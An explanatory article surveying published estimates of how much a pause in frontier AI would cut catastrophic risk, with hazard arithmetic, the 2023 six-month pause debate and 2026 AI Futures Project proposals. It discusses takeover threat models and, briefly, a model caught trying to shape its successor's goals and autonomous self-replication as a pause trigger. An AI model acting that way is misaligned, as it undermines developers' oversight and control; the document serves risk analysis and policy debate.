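# Published estimates of how much a pause in frontier AI would reduce catastrophic risk

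## What an estimate of a pause's effect measures

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, which a handful of companies train on very large stocks of specialized chips. A pause in frontier AI is a halt or strong slowdown in developing systems more capable than today's best, for a stated time or until a stated condition holds. People who propose a pause want to avert catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control to AI. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* recounts that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, has demanded an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large training runs. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, lists milder options for slowing a leading company. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) builds an economic model of two of these options: a temporary stop on capability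 gains and a cap on the risk that the company may run each month.

All these proposals are meant to give safety researchers more time before more dangerous systems are built. Their research covers alignment (getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and testing. If capabilities stop advancing while this research continues, people will know better how to handle the more dangerous systems when they arrive.

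Published estimates of how much a pause would reduce the risk vary widely. Two appear in the comments on *Winning the power to lose* (Grace, 2025), a short post on the discussion site LessWrong. Matthew Barnett, who places himself on the accelerationist side, puts the chance that AI directly causes human extinction within thirty years at roughly 4 percent, and he doubts that a one-year pause would meaningfully change it. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replies that a well-timed two-year pause would cut the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI by around half, and he is open to a five-year pause cutting it by more than half. The philosopher Nick Bostrom warns that a poorly implemented pause could do more harm than good, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which is otherwise mostly about how long it is worth waiting. Nobody has observed the effect of such a pause, so the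 figures are judgments or the outputs of models fitted to judgments.

### Three numbers that look alike

In the same thread, Greenblatt writes that, all things considered, he would accept about 0.1 percent of extra existential risk to have powerful AI a year sooner. This does not retract his first figure, because it does not depend on how much he thinks a pause would reduce risk. It depends on what else he thinks could go wrong in the extra year, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic that leaves worse people in charge of AI. Without those dangers, the only harm he counts from delay is the deaths that occur in the meantime, and the figure drops to 0.002 percent.

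A third quantity, the break-even rate, is the calculated yearly fall in AI risk at which another year of waiting neither gains nor loses value on a chosen measure. Logan Riggs makes a rough calculation in a comment under Grace's post. About 1 percent of the world's people die each year, so if powerful AI would save them, a one-year delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of doom by at least 1 percentage point. Another commenter, MichaelDickens, objected that this works only for someone who gives no weight to people not yet born, and Riggs agreed. The break-even rate is lower if the measure is humanity's survival. *A simple model of AI deployment risk* uses an example background extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year, which gives a break-even rate of about 0.1 percentage points, a tenth of Riggs's figure.

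Someone who would accept at most half a point of extra risk to skip a year of delay should want the delay whenever it removes more than half a point, so the most risk a person would accept is closely related to the break-even rate. Neither figure measures how much risk a pause would remove. Greenblatt calculates a break-even rate for someone who cares only about people now alive. He supposes that a year of delay is as bad as 0.5 percent of them dying, that a takeover is about as bad as three fifths of them dying, and that a takeover is 30 percent likely. On those figures, a year of delay is worthwhile if it removes about one fortieth of the takeover risk, or 0.75 points. He expects a good pause to remove far more than that. Barnett could accept the one fortieth threshold and still oppose the pause, because he expects it to remove almost none of the risk.

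### Points, shares and hazards

Two estimates of a pause's effect may use different units. Baseline risk is the probability of catastrophe that a person expects without a pause. A percentage-point reduction is the baseline minus the risk with a pause, and a relative reduction is the share of the baseline that a pause removes. A pause that halves the risk lowers it by 37.5 points from a baseline of 75 percent, but by only 5 points from a baseline of 10 percent. Someone who starts from 10 percent cannot claim a reduction of more than 10 points, however effective they think a pause would be, so people often disagree about the point reduction because they disagree about the baseline.

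A single probability for a whole period also hides when the danger comes. Models of pauses therefore usually work with a hazard: the chance, per month or per year, that catastrophe strikes now in a world that has escaped it so far. Adding up the hazard over a whole period gives a total, H, and the probability of catastrophe at some point in that period is

P = 1 − e^(−H)

The formula contains an exponential because the world survives a year only if it survives every month of it. The monthly chances of survival therefore multiply, and over many short intervals their product comes to e^(−H). In Gan's example, a hazard of 0.01 a month for twelve months gives H = 0.12 and P of about 11 percent, slightly less than the 12 percent from adding the monthly hazards. Conversely, H = −ln(1 − P), so a probability of 75 percent corresponds to H = 1.386. A hazard can exceed 1 because it is a rate. It reaches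 1.20 a month at the end of Gan's scenario of full-speed development, and a month at that rate would carry about a 70 percent chance of catastrophe.

Halving the hazard reduces the probability by less than half. If P starts at 75 percent, halving the hazard lowers H to 0.693 and P to 50 percent, which is only a third less. If P starts at 10 percent, it falls to 5.1 percent, and the distinction hardly matters. The distinction does matter in the AI Futures Project's worked example, where regulation lowers the risk from 75 percent to about 40 percent, removing 47 percent of the probability but 63 percent of the hazard.

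### Why going slower can add risk

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes two sources of hazard. State hazard accumulates for as long as a system of a given capability is in use, because each month gives a deployed model more time to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard comes with each advance to a more capable system, whose properties nobody yet knows, and depends on how far the frontier moves, not how fast. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, a talk at the American economists' annual meeting, call step hazard "transition risk" and treat the two separately.

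Gan writes the sum, before any safety research has done its work, as

H = ∫ h(F) t′(F) dF + ∫ k(F) dF

Here F is the capability of the best system, running from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end. The function h(F) is the state hazard per month at capability F, t′(F) is the number of months development takes per unit of capability at that point, and k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained. Only the first integral depends on time, so if development takes twice as long over every stretch of capability, the first integral doubles and the second does not change.

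In an invented example, the state hazard averages 0.02 a month, the steps add 0.36 in total, and development takes either 18 or 36 months.

| Path | State hazard, summed | Step hazard, summed | H | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 51% |
| 36 months, no new safety knowledge | 0.72 | 0.36 | 1.08 | 66% |
| 36 months, safety knowledge halves both hazards | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 42% |

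The slower path is more dangerous unless people learn something along the way. In this example, the extra knowledge has to remove a third of the hazard just to make the slow path as safe as the fast one. A complete halt differs somewhat because no steps occur while it lasts, but the steps still lie ahead, and existing systems keep running in the meantime.

The strength of this objection to pausing depends on how AI danger divides between the two kinds, which nobody has measured. Gan's scenario splits the danger equally between them as a modelling choice. Somebody who thinks nearly all the danger lies in the steps will see little downside to waiting.

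### What an estimate has to fix

Before anyone can compare two estimates, each has to settle five things:

1. what stops
2. for how long
3. starting when
4. who obeys
5. compared with what

Pauses can differ in which work stops and which continues. Gan models one pause in which all computing power goes to serving customers and another in which the power freed from capability research goes to safety research. Under his illustrative assumptions, safety knowledge grows at half its usual speed in the first and a little over twice its usual speed in the second, so the second produces more than four times as much learning over the same length of time. Greenblatt has in mind a pause that stops only advances in general capability, while companies keep applying their existing models and perhaps make them cheaper.

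Whether a pause is worthwhile can depend on its length. Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) at once with never launching it. He finds that for people who count only their own life expectancy, launching is worth even a very high risk of annihilation, because the alternative is certain death from age or disease. When these people can choose the launch date, they often do best to wait some years for the technology to become safer. An estimate for a permanent ban therefore cannot be used for a two-year pause, and a moratorium with no fixed end has no single length to model.

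The effect of a pause depends on when it starts. Tom Davidson, in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum that he calls very tentative, would choose an international pause in two years over one now because AI could by then be capable enough to help substantially with the safety problems. He thinks this might plausibly make a pause ten times as beneficial. But a later pause also carries a higher state hazard. In Gan's scenario, a twelve-month pause at the very start adds only 0.018 to H, since the system then in use is not very dangerous. By the end of the period, the state hazard alone is 0.60 a month, so a one-month pause from which nobody learned anything would carry about a 45 percent chance of catastrophe. The best time to pause is presumably somewhere in between, when AI is capable enough to help safety researchers but not yet too dangerous to keep running.

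Gan assumes that the company complies with the pause, and he does not model its rivals. He uses them only to set a limit on the delay, which he takes from the AI Futures Project's estimate that the closest rival country would need about a year to catch up if the leader's frontier halted. A risk reduction calculated this way measures the effect of a pause that people comply with. The expected effect of announcing a pause could be much smaller, and it would also differ between a pause that one country imposes on its own companies and one that all the leading countries join.

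The last item, the comparison, includes the baseline, the event and the period. Gan's 75 percent is for an irreversible loss of human control during about a year and a half of very fast progress. He also cites the forecasting group Samotsvety's figure of 25 percent for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. Such numbers differ partly because of wording. Barnett's 4 percent is for extinction, while Greenblatt's 30 percent is for a takeover if powerful AI arrives. Greenblatt thinks about a quarter of takeovers would end in extinction, and his figure for extinction is about 6 percent once he allows for the chance that powerful AI does not arrive.

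A baseline also includes a guess about what people would do without a pause. Greenblatt's estimate that risk would halve compares two years of work, most of it on safety, with a default in which the critical period lasts a few months and safety gets a small share of the effort. Someone who expects that period to last several years without a pause already expects much of the safety work to happen, and would estimate a smaller effect from the same two years.

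## The 2023 debate over a six-month pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large risks from AI, nuclear weapons and biotechnology, published an open letter. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 earlier that month. The letter called for a public, verifiable pause that included "all key actors", and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it. Fortune (2023) pointed out that the letter contained no method of verification.

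The letter proposes two uses for the pause. Laboratories and outside experts would write shared, independently audited safety protocols strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers would also help policymakers set up regulators, track large stocks of computing power, assign liability for harm and fund safety research. Companies could keep selling and improving their existing systems. The letter warns of "profound risks" and of losing control of civilization, but it doesn't estimate the probability of catastrophe or how much a six-month pause would reduce it.

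A week later, the Future of Life Institute conceded in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) that the governance work "will undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". It mainly hoped that the racing companies would use the pause to agree on a safer way to proceed, and that the pause would channel political will. It also said that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. The short duration therefore limited the pause's downsides, but also how much anyone could finish before training resumed.

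In April 2023, the Future of Life Institute followed the letter with a policy paper, *Policymaking in the Pause*. Its seven recommendations include compulsory outside audits, regulated access to computing power and more money for technical safety research. In the paper, the computer scientist Peter Stone argues that a pause would also let people gain some experience of how existing systems "can be used and misused" before anyone builds the next one. This benefit would not depend on new research results.

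### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered the letter in TIME on 29 March. He thought a six-month moratorium would be better than none, but he declined to sign because he thought the letter asked for far too little. AI research had taken more than sixty years to produce the systems of 2023, and he thought making superhuman AI safe, only in the sense that it does not kill everyone, could reasonably take at least half as long. He also expected no chance to learn by trial and error, because a failed first attempt would leave nobody alive to try again.

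He therefore called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. The limit on computing power would be lowered over the years as training methods became more efficient, and the countries enforcing the ban would have to be willing to bomb a data center used to violate it. In an addendum, he wrote that he did not expect anyone to adopt the proposal.

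Yudkowsky's figure of thirty years or more is one of the few from 2023 that connects the length of a pause to safety. He attached no probability to it, writing only that everyone's death was the most likely result of building superhuman AI under anything like current conditions. A commenter on *Pausing AI developments isn't enough*, a forum thread about the article, put his probability of doom above 99 percent and said their own, like that of most AI experts, was below 20 percent. The commenter used these baseline probabilities to argue about whether a ban could justify a risk of nuclear war, and neither is an estimate of what a shorter pause would achieve.

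If the risk fell evenly from near certainty to zero over thirty years, a six-month pause, one sixtieth of that time, would remove about 1.7 percentage points. Yudkowsky would presumably expect less, because he thinks AI could still kill everyone if the safety problem were only partly solved. He therefore had little reason to expect much from the pause the letter proposed, even though his baseline risk estimate was perhaps the highest in the debate.

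### The forum debate of September 2023

In September, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism organized a debate about pausing on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people concerned about AI risk write. The EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)* lists the posts, and most of the main ones appeared from 16 to 25 September. The blogger Scott Alexander summarized them the next month in *Pause For Thought* (2023). According to Alexander, the organizers could find nobody to defend a simple six-month pause, although many participants had signed the letter. He called the letter a watered-down compromise that people had signed to show support for one or another stronger position behind it.

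Most participants thought the companies needed more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, so a six-month ban on training might delay nothing. In a risk estimate, the pause's effective delay (how much later dangerous capabilities arrive) would then be close to zero.

Many also worried about what would happen when the pause ended. Chips would keep getting better and cheaper during the pause, so companies could then advance in a sudden jump instead of gradually. This built-up potential for fast progress is called an overhang. It matters because developers can find and fix problems more easily when each system is only a little stronger than the last. The companies most concerned about safety were also the most likely to obey, so they would lose some of their lead if the pause were badly enforced. Alexander reports no estimate of how large the jump would be or how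 much risk it would add.

Alexander sorted the proposals into five groups. Besides the simple pause and no pause at all, he described these:

- **Surgical pause.** The leading developers wait until just before AI becomes dangerous, then stop for as long as their lead allows. If the West were two years ahead of China, he reckoned, the right length would be just under two years.
- **Regulatory pause.** Development stops until governments have set up an agency that can test and license frontier models.
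- **Total stop.** Governments ban frontier development outright, which he thought might buy a few decades.

Some participants doubted that a pause of any length would help. In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose opposed even a pause that every country joined, and Matthew Barnett warned that a temporary pause might become indefinite.

The case for a surgical pause rests partly on the claim that safety researchers learn more from studying stronger models. If so, a six-month pause in 2023 would have been less useful than one later. Alexander had asked a handful of alignment researchers, who told him they still had plenty of work to do on GPT-4. This is weak evidence, as he acknowledged, but it counts against the idea that an early pause would have left them with nothing useful to do.

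Most of his own figures are baselines. He put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20 percent. He also thought that if nobody ever built advanced AI, there was at least a 50 percent chance that within a hundred years humanity would be dead or in steep decline from other causes, such as engineered pandemics. Using an online forecasting tool that predicted transformative AI for 2040, he found that even drastic limits on computing power would delay it to 2070 at the latest, or by thirty years at most. He did not estimate how much that delay would reduce the risk, and wrote only that short, carefully tailored pauses could improve the odds "by a lot".

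### Conditions in place of a fixed term

In one of the debate posts, *Aim for conditional pauses*, an anonymous researcher at a major AI laboratory compared five policies, setting aside how hard each would be to achieve.

| Policy | What happens | The researcher's view |
|---|---|---|
| Full steam ahead | Companies scale up as fast as they can | Drastically increases existential risk |
| Iterative deployment | Companies release systems, watch for harm and fix it | Better than full speed |
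| Conditional pause | Development stops when a model reaches a set level of danger, until the developer shows that the risk is under control | Much better than iterative deployment |
| Unconditional temporary pause | Governments ban systems above a computing limit, such as anything stronger than GPT-4 | Clearly worse than a conditional pause, perhaps worse than iterative deployment |
| Unconditional permanent pause | Governments stop all progress toward human-level AI, including research on chips and algorithms | Possibly the best outcome, but unrealistic |

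The letter's proposal belongs in the fourth row. The researcher preferred the third mainly because a later pause gives safety researchers stronger models to work on. It might also last longer, since people would probably become more willing to stop as the evidence of danger became clearer. More people would support it, and no company would have to stop anything it was already doing.

One possible trigger for a pause in the post is a model that can do 80 percent of the subtasks involved in copying itself and surviving on its own, with 80 percent reliability. To further reduce the chance of stopping too late, the researcher suggested pausing once a model passes ten or more of the tasks devised by ARC Evals, a group that tested models for dangerous abilities. The researcher also assumed that the resources needed to destroy the world fall by a factor of about 3.2 each year. A computing limit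 would have to fall just as fast to keep the same protection, by a factor of 1.8 over six months and 100,000 over ten years, so a long ban would become much stricter than a short one.

The researcher could imagine a well-designed conditional pause removing a significant part of the total risk, but did not estimate how much. In the comments, a supporter of an early ban replied that treaties take years to negotiate and that nobody could clearly define how much danger was too much. That commenter wanted a blanket limit on very large models until regulators could judge individual systems. Other commenters discussed the danger that better algorithms would push an existing model past the threshold after the pause began. One suggestion was to leave a safety margin, keep testing released models and withdraw any that became too capable.

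The researcher also wrote that becoming more optimistic or pessimistic about alignment would not change their view of pausing, which depends on whether a pause improves on what would otherwise happen. David Manheim, another participant, came away with the impression that optimists about alignment opposed pausing, while most pessimists were open to evidence that particular systems were safe. The two observations are compatible because the same relative reduction removes fewer percentage points from an optimist's lower baseline risk, so an optimist can more easily conclude that the drawbacks of delay outweigh the benefit.

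### What six months could remove

Other baselines from that year were close to Alexander's. *Taking control* (2023), a paper on policies to prevent extinction by AI, cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of a 10 to 25 percent chance of a "civilization-scale catastrophe". That term could include more than extinction or permanent loss of control, and his figure does not measure the effect of a pause. Estimating the effect of the letter's proposal from any of these baselines also requires an estimate of how quickly the risk falls during a pause.

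Suppose each extra year of safety work removes 10 percent of whatever risk remains. After six months the probability of catastrophe is √0.9, or about 0.949, of what it was. The pause has removed about 5 percent of the baseline, which is half a point if the baseline is 10 percent. The 10 percent rate is only an assumption for the calculation, but the calculation can also run the other way. If B is the baseline and g the desired reduction, both in percentage points, the risk has to fall each year by a share

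r = 1 − (1 − g/B)²

The square appears because a year contains two periods of six months.

| Baseline | Points removed in six months at 10% a year | Yearly fall needed to remove 3 points | Yearly fall needed to remove 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 51% | 75% |
| 20% | 1.0 | 28% | 44% |
| 25% | 1.3 | 23% | 36% |

Someone who expects the letter's six-month pause to lower the risk from 10 percent to 7 percent must believe that safety work cuts the risk in half every year. Lowering it from 25 percent to 22 percent would require a cut of a little under a quarter a year. If safety work cut the risk by 10 percent a year, going from 10 percent to 7 percent would take nearly three and a half years.

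If six months of safety work lowers the probability of catastrophe by 5 percent of its value, a 99 percent baseline falls by about 5 points, which makes the pause appear more valuable at very high baselines. If the work instead lowers the summed hazard by 10 percent a year, the same baseline falls only to 98.7 percent. The two methods differ by less than 0.2 points for baselines between 10 and 25 percent.

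The table also assumes that a six-month pause delays dangerous systems by six months. If the companies would have spent four of those months preparing anyway, the effective delay is two months. If each year of delay cuts the risk by a tenth, a two-month delay lowers a baseline risk of 10 percent by less than 0.2 percentage points.

Supporters of the letter could fairly answer that they were not counting only on a steady flow of research. A pause that led to a working regulator or a lasting agreement between companies might lower the risk for years afterward, and that benefit would depend little on whether the pause lasted five months or seven. But an estimate would then need the probability of such an outcome both with and without the pause. The letter and the institute's FAQ contain neither figure.

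### From six months to a condition

The six months passed without a pause. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) still reported some political movement: the European Union had strengthened its draft AI law, Congress had held hearings and the White House had called emergency meetings. Some of the attention that supporters hoped a pause would bring had arrived without one. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, was less satisfied, noting that no new laws had passed and that nobody had found a way to stop language models from making things up or to guarantee that they would behave ethically. This gives a rough idea of what six months without a pause produced, though laboratories might have done better if they had halted training and moved their staff to safety work.

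By then the institute was asking for registration of large stocks of computing power, audits, and licenses that developers could obtain only by proving their systems safe. Such a license works like a conditional pause, because the developer must wait until it has the proof, however long that takes. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), Holden Karnofsky favored a pause that would last until people knew how to go further with negligible catastrophic risk, and he thought such pauses might add up to decades. On 1 November, Marketplace's *You realized the AI you're creating may be dangerous. Now what?* (2023) reported that there had still been no moratorium.

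Companies later trained far more capable systems than GPT-4. In October 2026 Nautilus reported that the governments of the United States and China had so far refused to slow AI through regulation. It also published an interview with two people who helped write a new proposal for a pause of about ten years, twenty times as long as the minimum in the 2023 letter. Their plan would replace the chips that can train frontier models with chips that can only run existing ones. The plan assumes that both countries want to pause if each can verify that the other is pausing too.

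## The case that a short, well-timed pause removes much of the risk

Some of the largest published estimates of a pause's effect are for pauses of only one to five years. The people who make these estimates care most about timing, and want the pause to come when AI systems are nearly dangerous, because researchers could then study those systems directly and use them for safety research. On this view, a month of safety work then is worth far more than a month of it in 2023.

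Most of the figures come from a small circle of people. Ryan Greenblatt, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland all helped write *AI 2040*, a policy scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, and Kokotajlo is the group's executive director (Hamamoto, *What Is AI 2040?*, 2026, a consultancy's guide to the scenario). They have presumably discussed these questions with each other for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be.

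### Why late months might count for so much

In 2025 comments under Grace's post, Greenblatt argued for a late pause. He expects progress to become very fast once AI can automate AI research. Going from AI about as capable as human experts to AI far beyond them could then take less than a year, possibly less than four months. Companies would have only a few months between getting AIs good enough to take over alignment research and having to hand it over. People would barely have time to see how the handover was going, and some of the work would be too open-ended for humans to check. Barnett had objected that a pause would cut safety researchers off from the feedback that comes with developing and using AI. Greenblatt answered that a takeoff this fast would disrupt that feedback anyway.

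He would therefore make the pause conditional. Developers would slow down only as much as needed to leave at least two and a half years between AI that can automate AI research and AI far beyond human ability. He would not pause if that gap looked likely to be much longer anyway, or if researchers had already solved alignment robustly enough to make a quick handover safe, though he doubts they will. If his estimate that a pause halves the risk applies only to cases where the pause happens, the average effect across all cases is smaller.

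The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a blog post from August 2026, also favors gaining time late in AI development over gaining it early. The group thinks that going too fast is most dangerous late in the process, and that the AIs of that period will be smart enough to help with alignment and governance. One of its own proposals would require companies to use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that they publish. The group criticizes this proposal because most of the time gained would come at fairly low capability levels. Another proposal would bar companies from using a model to help with AI research until nine months after it finished training. That would slow the later stages more, and it would have the largest effect if takeoff would otherwise be fast.

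A late pause works only if someone recognizes when to start it. The group is confident that aggressive slowing should start at roughly the "Automated Coder" milestone, when companies would rather dismiss all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median dates for this milestone range from 2027 to 2030, and they disagree about whether starting today would be good. They also say a plan to wait could fail if the government changes its mind, or if people agree that AI has reached the milestone only after it has passed more dangerous ones. An estimate of how much a well-timed pause would reduce risk does not account for these failures.

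### Estimates for one, two and five years

Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI partly out of disillusionment with where AI regulation was heading, estimated in the comments under Tabarrok's *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (22 April 2024) that a one-year pause around the time of AGI would bring about 50 percent of the benefits of a ten-year pause. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work. He called this estimate an initial guess and "not super stable". He also thought the one-year pause would improve the chances of AGI going well by at least double-digit percentage points.

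These figures imply that a ten-year pause would improve the odds by at least 20 points, so Kokotajlo must have put the chance of AGI going badly at 20 percent or more. Barnett replied that his own estimate of doom was not much above 10 percent, which leaves little room for a double-digit improvement. "Going well" may also mean more than avoiding extinction or a loss of control, so part of the improvement could come from preventing lesser failures.

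The guess also implies that the first year of a pause reduces risk as much as the next nine combined. If safety work removed a steady 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, the first year would bring only about 15 percent of the ten-year benefit. For the first year to bring half, it would have to remove about half of all the risk a pause can remove. Kokotajlo did not explain in the thread why he expected the benefit to come so early. He added that even if he were much more optimistic about alignment, a year's pause around AGI could plausibly lower the risk by more than 0.7 percentage points, roughly the share of people who die each year.

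Greenblatt estimated under Grace's post that a well-timed two-year pause would cut the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI by around a half, or maybe a third. He also wrote that a factor of two felt about right for a well-timed pause or slowdown of five years "or shorter", and that he would be sympathetic to a higher figure. From his baseline of about 30 percent, halving the risk removes about 15 percentage points and cutting it by a third removes about 10.

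The 0.1 percent per year in the same discussion is the existential risk that Greenblatt would accept to get AI sooner, not an estimate of a pause's effect. At that rate, he would accept half a percentage point of risk to avoid a five-year delay, but he expects the five-year pause to remove about 15 points, some thirty times as much. Another commenter, habryka, thought that a society would accept closer to 0.01 percent per year. Greenblatt explained that he was assuming the United States is already acting strongly against misalignment and has accepted many years of delay. Each further year would then carry about a 1 percent risk that some outside shock leaves AI development under worse management.

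### From more safety work to less risk

All of these estimates are judgments rather than results from a model, but Greenblatt gave some of the arithmetic behind his. By default, he expects the companies to work on alignment for a few months between the full automation of AI research and the handover, using perhaps 7 percent of their effort. A two-year pause could raise this to two years and perhaps 70 percent of their effort. He counts this as ten times as much time and ten times as much effort during that time, and notes that under most guesses about the returns to effort, such an increase would reduce the risk by a decent amount.

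Together, the two increases multiply the amount of safety work by a hundred, which is between six and seven doublings. If every doubling removes the same share of the remaining risk, each has to remove only about 10 percent for the hundredfold increase to halve the risk. The same assumption also gives the effects of other pause lengths.

| Length of pause | Safety work, compared with the default | Share of the risk removed | Points removed from a 30% baseline |
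|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50 times | 45% | 13 |
| 2 years | 100 times | 50% | 15 |
| 5 years | 250 times | 56% | 17 |
| 10 years | 500 times | 61% | 18 |

Greenblatt did not make this calculation, but his two-year and five-year estimates are nearly the same, as they should be under this rule. The rule also produces an early benefit like the one Kokotajlo expects. The first year brings almost three quarters of the benefit of a ten-year pause, more than the half he guessed.

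However, the rule overstates the benefit of very short pauses. It implies that a one-month pause would remove about a fifth of the risk, but only because the default amount of safety work is so small when the calculation excludes everything researchers did before AI research became automated. Greenblatt expects there to be a lot of this earlier work, but he thinks it might not carry over to the new systems.

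Much depends on whether he is right about that. If the earlier work was worth eight months of the companies' full effort, the two-year pause would only triple the total, and each doubling of that total would have to remove about 35 percent of the risk, instead of 10, for the pause to halve it. Someone who thinks today's alignment methods will mostly work on much stronger models should therefore expect a late pause to add less, and probably also starts with a lower estimate of the risk without a pause.

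Counting effort this way also treats all safety work as equally useful. A hundred times as much work in a few weeks would not replace two years of it, because researchers have to run experiments in sequence, learning from each one. This favors Greenblatt's side, since a pause provides time as well as labor. But moving a lot of money and staff to safety without a pause would still provide part of the benefit.

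### The worked example of August 2026

The AI Futures Project attached more detailed figures to one of its proposals for slowing American companies. It published them shortly after more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support work on ways to pace AI development. The group suggests a pause as a stopgap, which the government could enforce by requiring companies to spend all their computing power on serving customers. It would most prefer a monthly limit on the existential risk each company may create, if a government could run such a regime competently. Outside assessors with the same access to the company as its employees would judge that risk.

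In the group's example, assessors estimate that at full speed it would take 1.5 years to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that surpasses top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. They put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover during such a takeoff at 75 percent. With the risk limits in place, they think the chance could fall to around 40 percent while the United States stays ahead of China. With three frontier companies, the group writes, this means an average risk of roughly 1 percent per company per month. The group says it is highly uncertain about both takeoff speed and the difficulty of alignment, and offers the numbers "for the sake of example".

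A 40 percent chance of takeover corresponds to a summed hazard of −ln(0.6), or 0.511. Dividing that by 18 months and three companies gives 0.95 percent per company per month, which matches the group's rough monthly figure. The 75 percent chance at full speed works out to about 2.6 percent per company per month.

But 18 months is the length of the takeoff at full speed, and the limits are meant to lengthen it. The group does not say how long the regulated takeoff would last. One rough guide to the added time is its estimate that China would need a year to catch up with a halted United States. That is longer than the raw lead of four to eight months because much of China's progress draws on American models and algorithms. If the takeoff lasted a year longer, 30 months in all, each company could incur only 0.57 percent risk a month for the total to stay at 40 percent. If regulators kept the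 limit at 1 percent for 30 months and the companies used all of it, the chance of takeover would be about 59 percent, and less than half of the 35-point improvement would remain. A regulator who sets a monthly limit therefore also needs to estimate how many months it will apply.

The group expects the early months to carry less risk than the late ones, so it would set the maximum for any single month above the average. It concedes that even 1 percent is "enormously high", and compares it with a US aviation rule that allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. It also thinks companies might find 1 percent extremely hard to achieve when AI is changing that quickly.

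The limits would lower the risk in other ways besides delay. A company that caught a model trying to shape its successor's goals would have a reason to withdraw the model until it had a fix. Companies could agree to use safer algorithms that are ten times less efficient, because doing so would lower each company's assessed risk. They could also move ahead whenever they had a strong case that the next step was safe. Some of the 35 points would come from these measures, so a plain pause of the same length would presumably remove less risk.

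The regime also depends on the assessors estimating risk accurately. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, already assesses companies that voluntarily give it access, but the METR report the group cites contains no quantitative estimates of risk. The group expects companies to press assessors to find their systems safe. It adds that people may not agree on when a takeover has happened, because an AI would gain power in many steps. Some might date the takeover from the moment a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's own data center, and others from much later.

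### Estimates for plans with more and less time

A month before the worked example, Lifland estimated the takeover risk under several strategies for the *AI 2040* scenario. Hamamoto reproduces his estimates, which apply if the United States attempts each plan from early 2029. Lifland gave the chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover, so the risks below are 100 percent minus his numbers. The time runs from AI that automates coding to AI capable of taking over, while the worked example uses a different end point.

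| Plan | Time between the two milestones | Risk of takeover | Points below racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race at nearly full speed | about 1 year | 75% | – |
| Leading company spends some of its lead on safety | about 1.1 years | 60% | 15 |
| Domestic regulation | about 1.5 years | 55% | 20 |
| Sabotage of China's program to gain time | about 2 to 3 years | 50% | 25 |
| Verified international slowdown | about 6 years | 28% | 47 |

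Lifland calls himself "very much not confident" in the exact estimates, and is confident only that the international slowdown is substantially better than the plans above it in the table. His figures are medians across the ways people might carry out each plan, well or badly. That may be why he gives domestic regulation a 55 percent risk, while the worked example, which assumes the limits are in place and working, has around 40 percent. A reader who took the example's 35-point reduction as the group's forecast for American regulation would expect 15 points more than Lifland does.

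The 15-point difference between racing and spending some of the lead is hard to attribute to the extra time, because the two plans differ by only about five weeks. They differ much more in safety effort. In the racing plan, a company may spend as little as 1 percent of its resources on safety, whereas in the story written for the slower plan, companies propose to spend 20 percent of their computing power on safety research. Similarly, half of Greenblatt's hundredfold increase, on a logarithmic scale, comes from the larger share of effort spent on safety. If Lifland's estimate is about right, much of what a short pause achieves depends on whether the companies use it for safety work.

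After that, each additional year reduces risk by less. Going from domestic regulation to the international slowdown adds about four and a half years and lowers the risk by 27 points, or 6 points a year. That rate may overstate the effect of time alone, because the international plan also makes almost all AI research public and lets each country inspect the other's data centers.

The people who produced these figures do not claim that a short slowdown would make AI safe. In *AI 2040* they call the plan in which the leading company gives up some of its lead "better than Plan D, but still a bad plan", where Plan D is the race. In Hamamoto's summary, they expect the safety teams to be understaffed, hurried and overconfident, and do not think a few extra months would make up for this. The AI Futures Project thinks domestic measures can gain at most a year or so unless China also slows down, while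 international agreements could gain years and potentially decades.

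## The case that only many years of agreed restraint are enough

Halving a 30 percent risk of catastrophe leaves 15 percent. Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland all expect a lot from a short pause, but their *AI 2040* recommends that the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence by about ten years. The argument for the longer slowdown goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody is within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligence.
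2. The United States leads China by much less time than the work will take.
3. Making the risk very small therefore takes an agreement that slows both countries for many years.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argued that only many years of agreed restraint would be enough. He was responding on 1 December to an essay Amodei had published the day before, which said that the right choices could make the risks "very small". Lifland took Amodei to mean that American measures might be enough, though Amodei did not say so outright. In disagreeing, Lifland gave no number for either "very small" or "many years".

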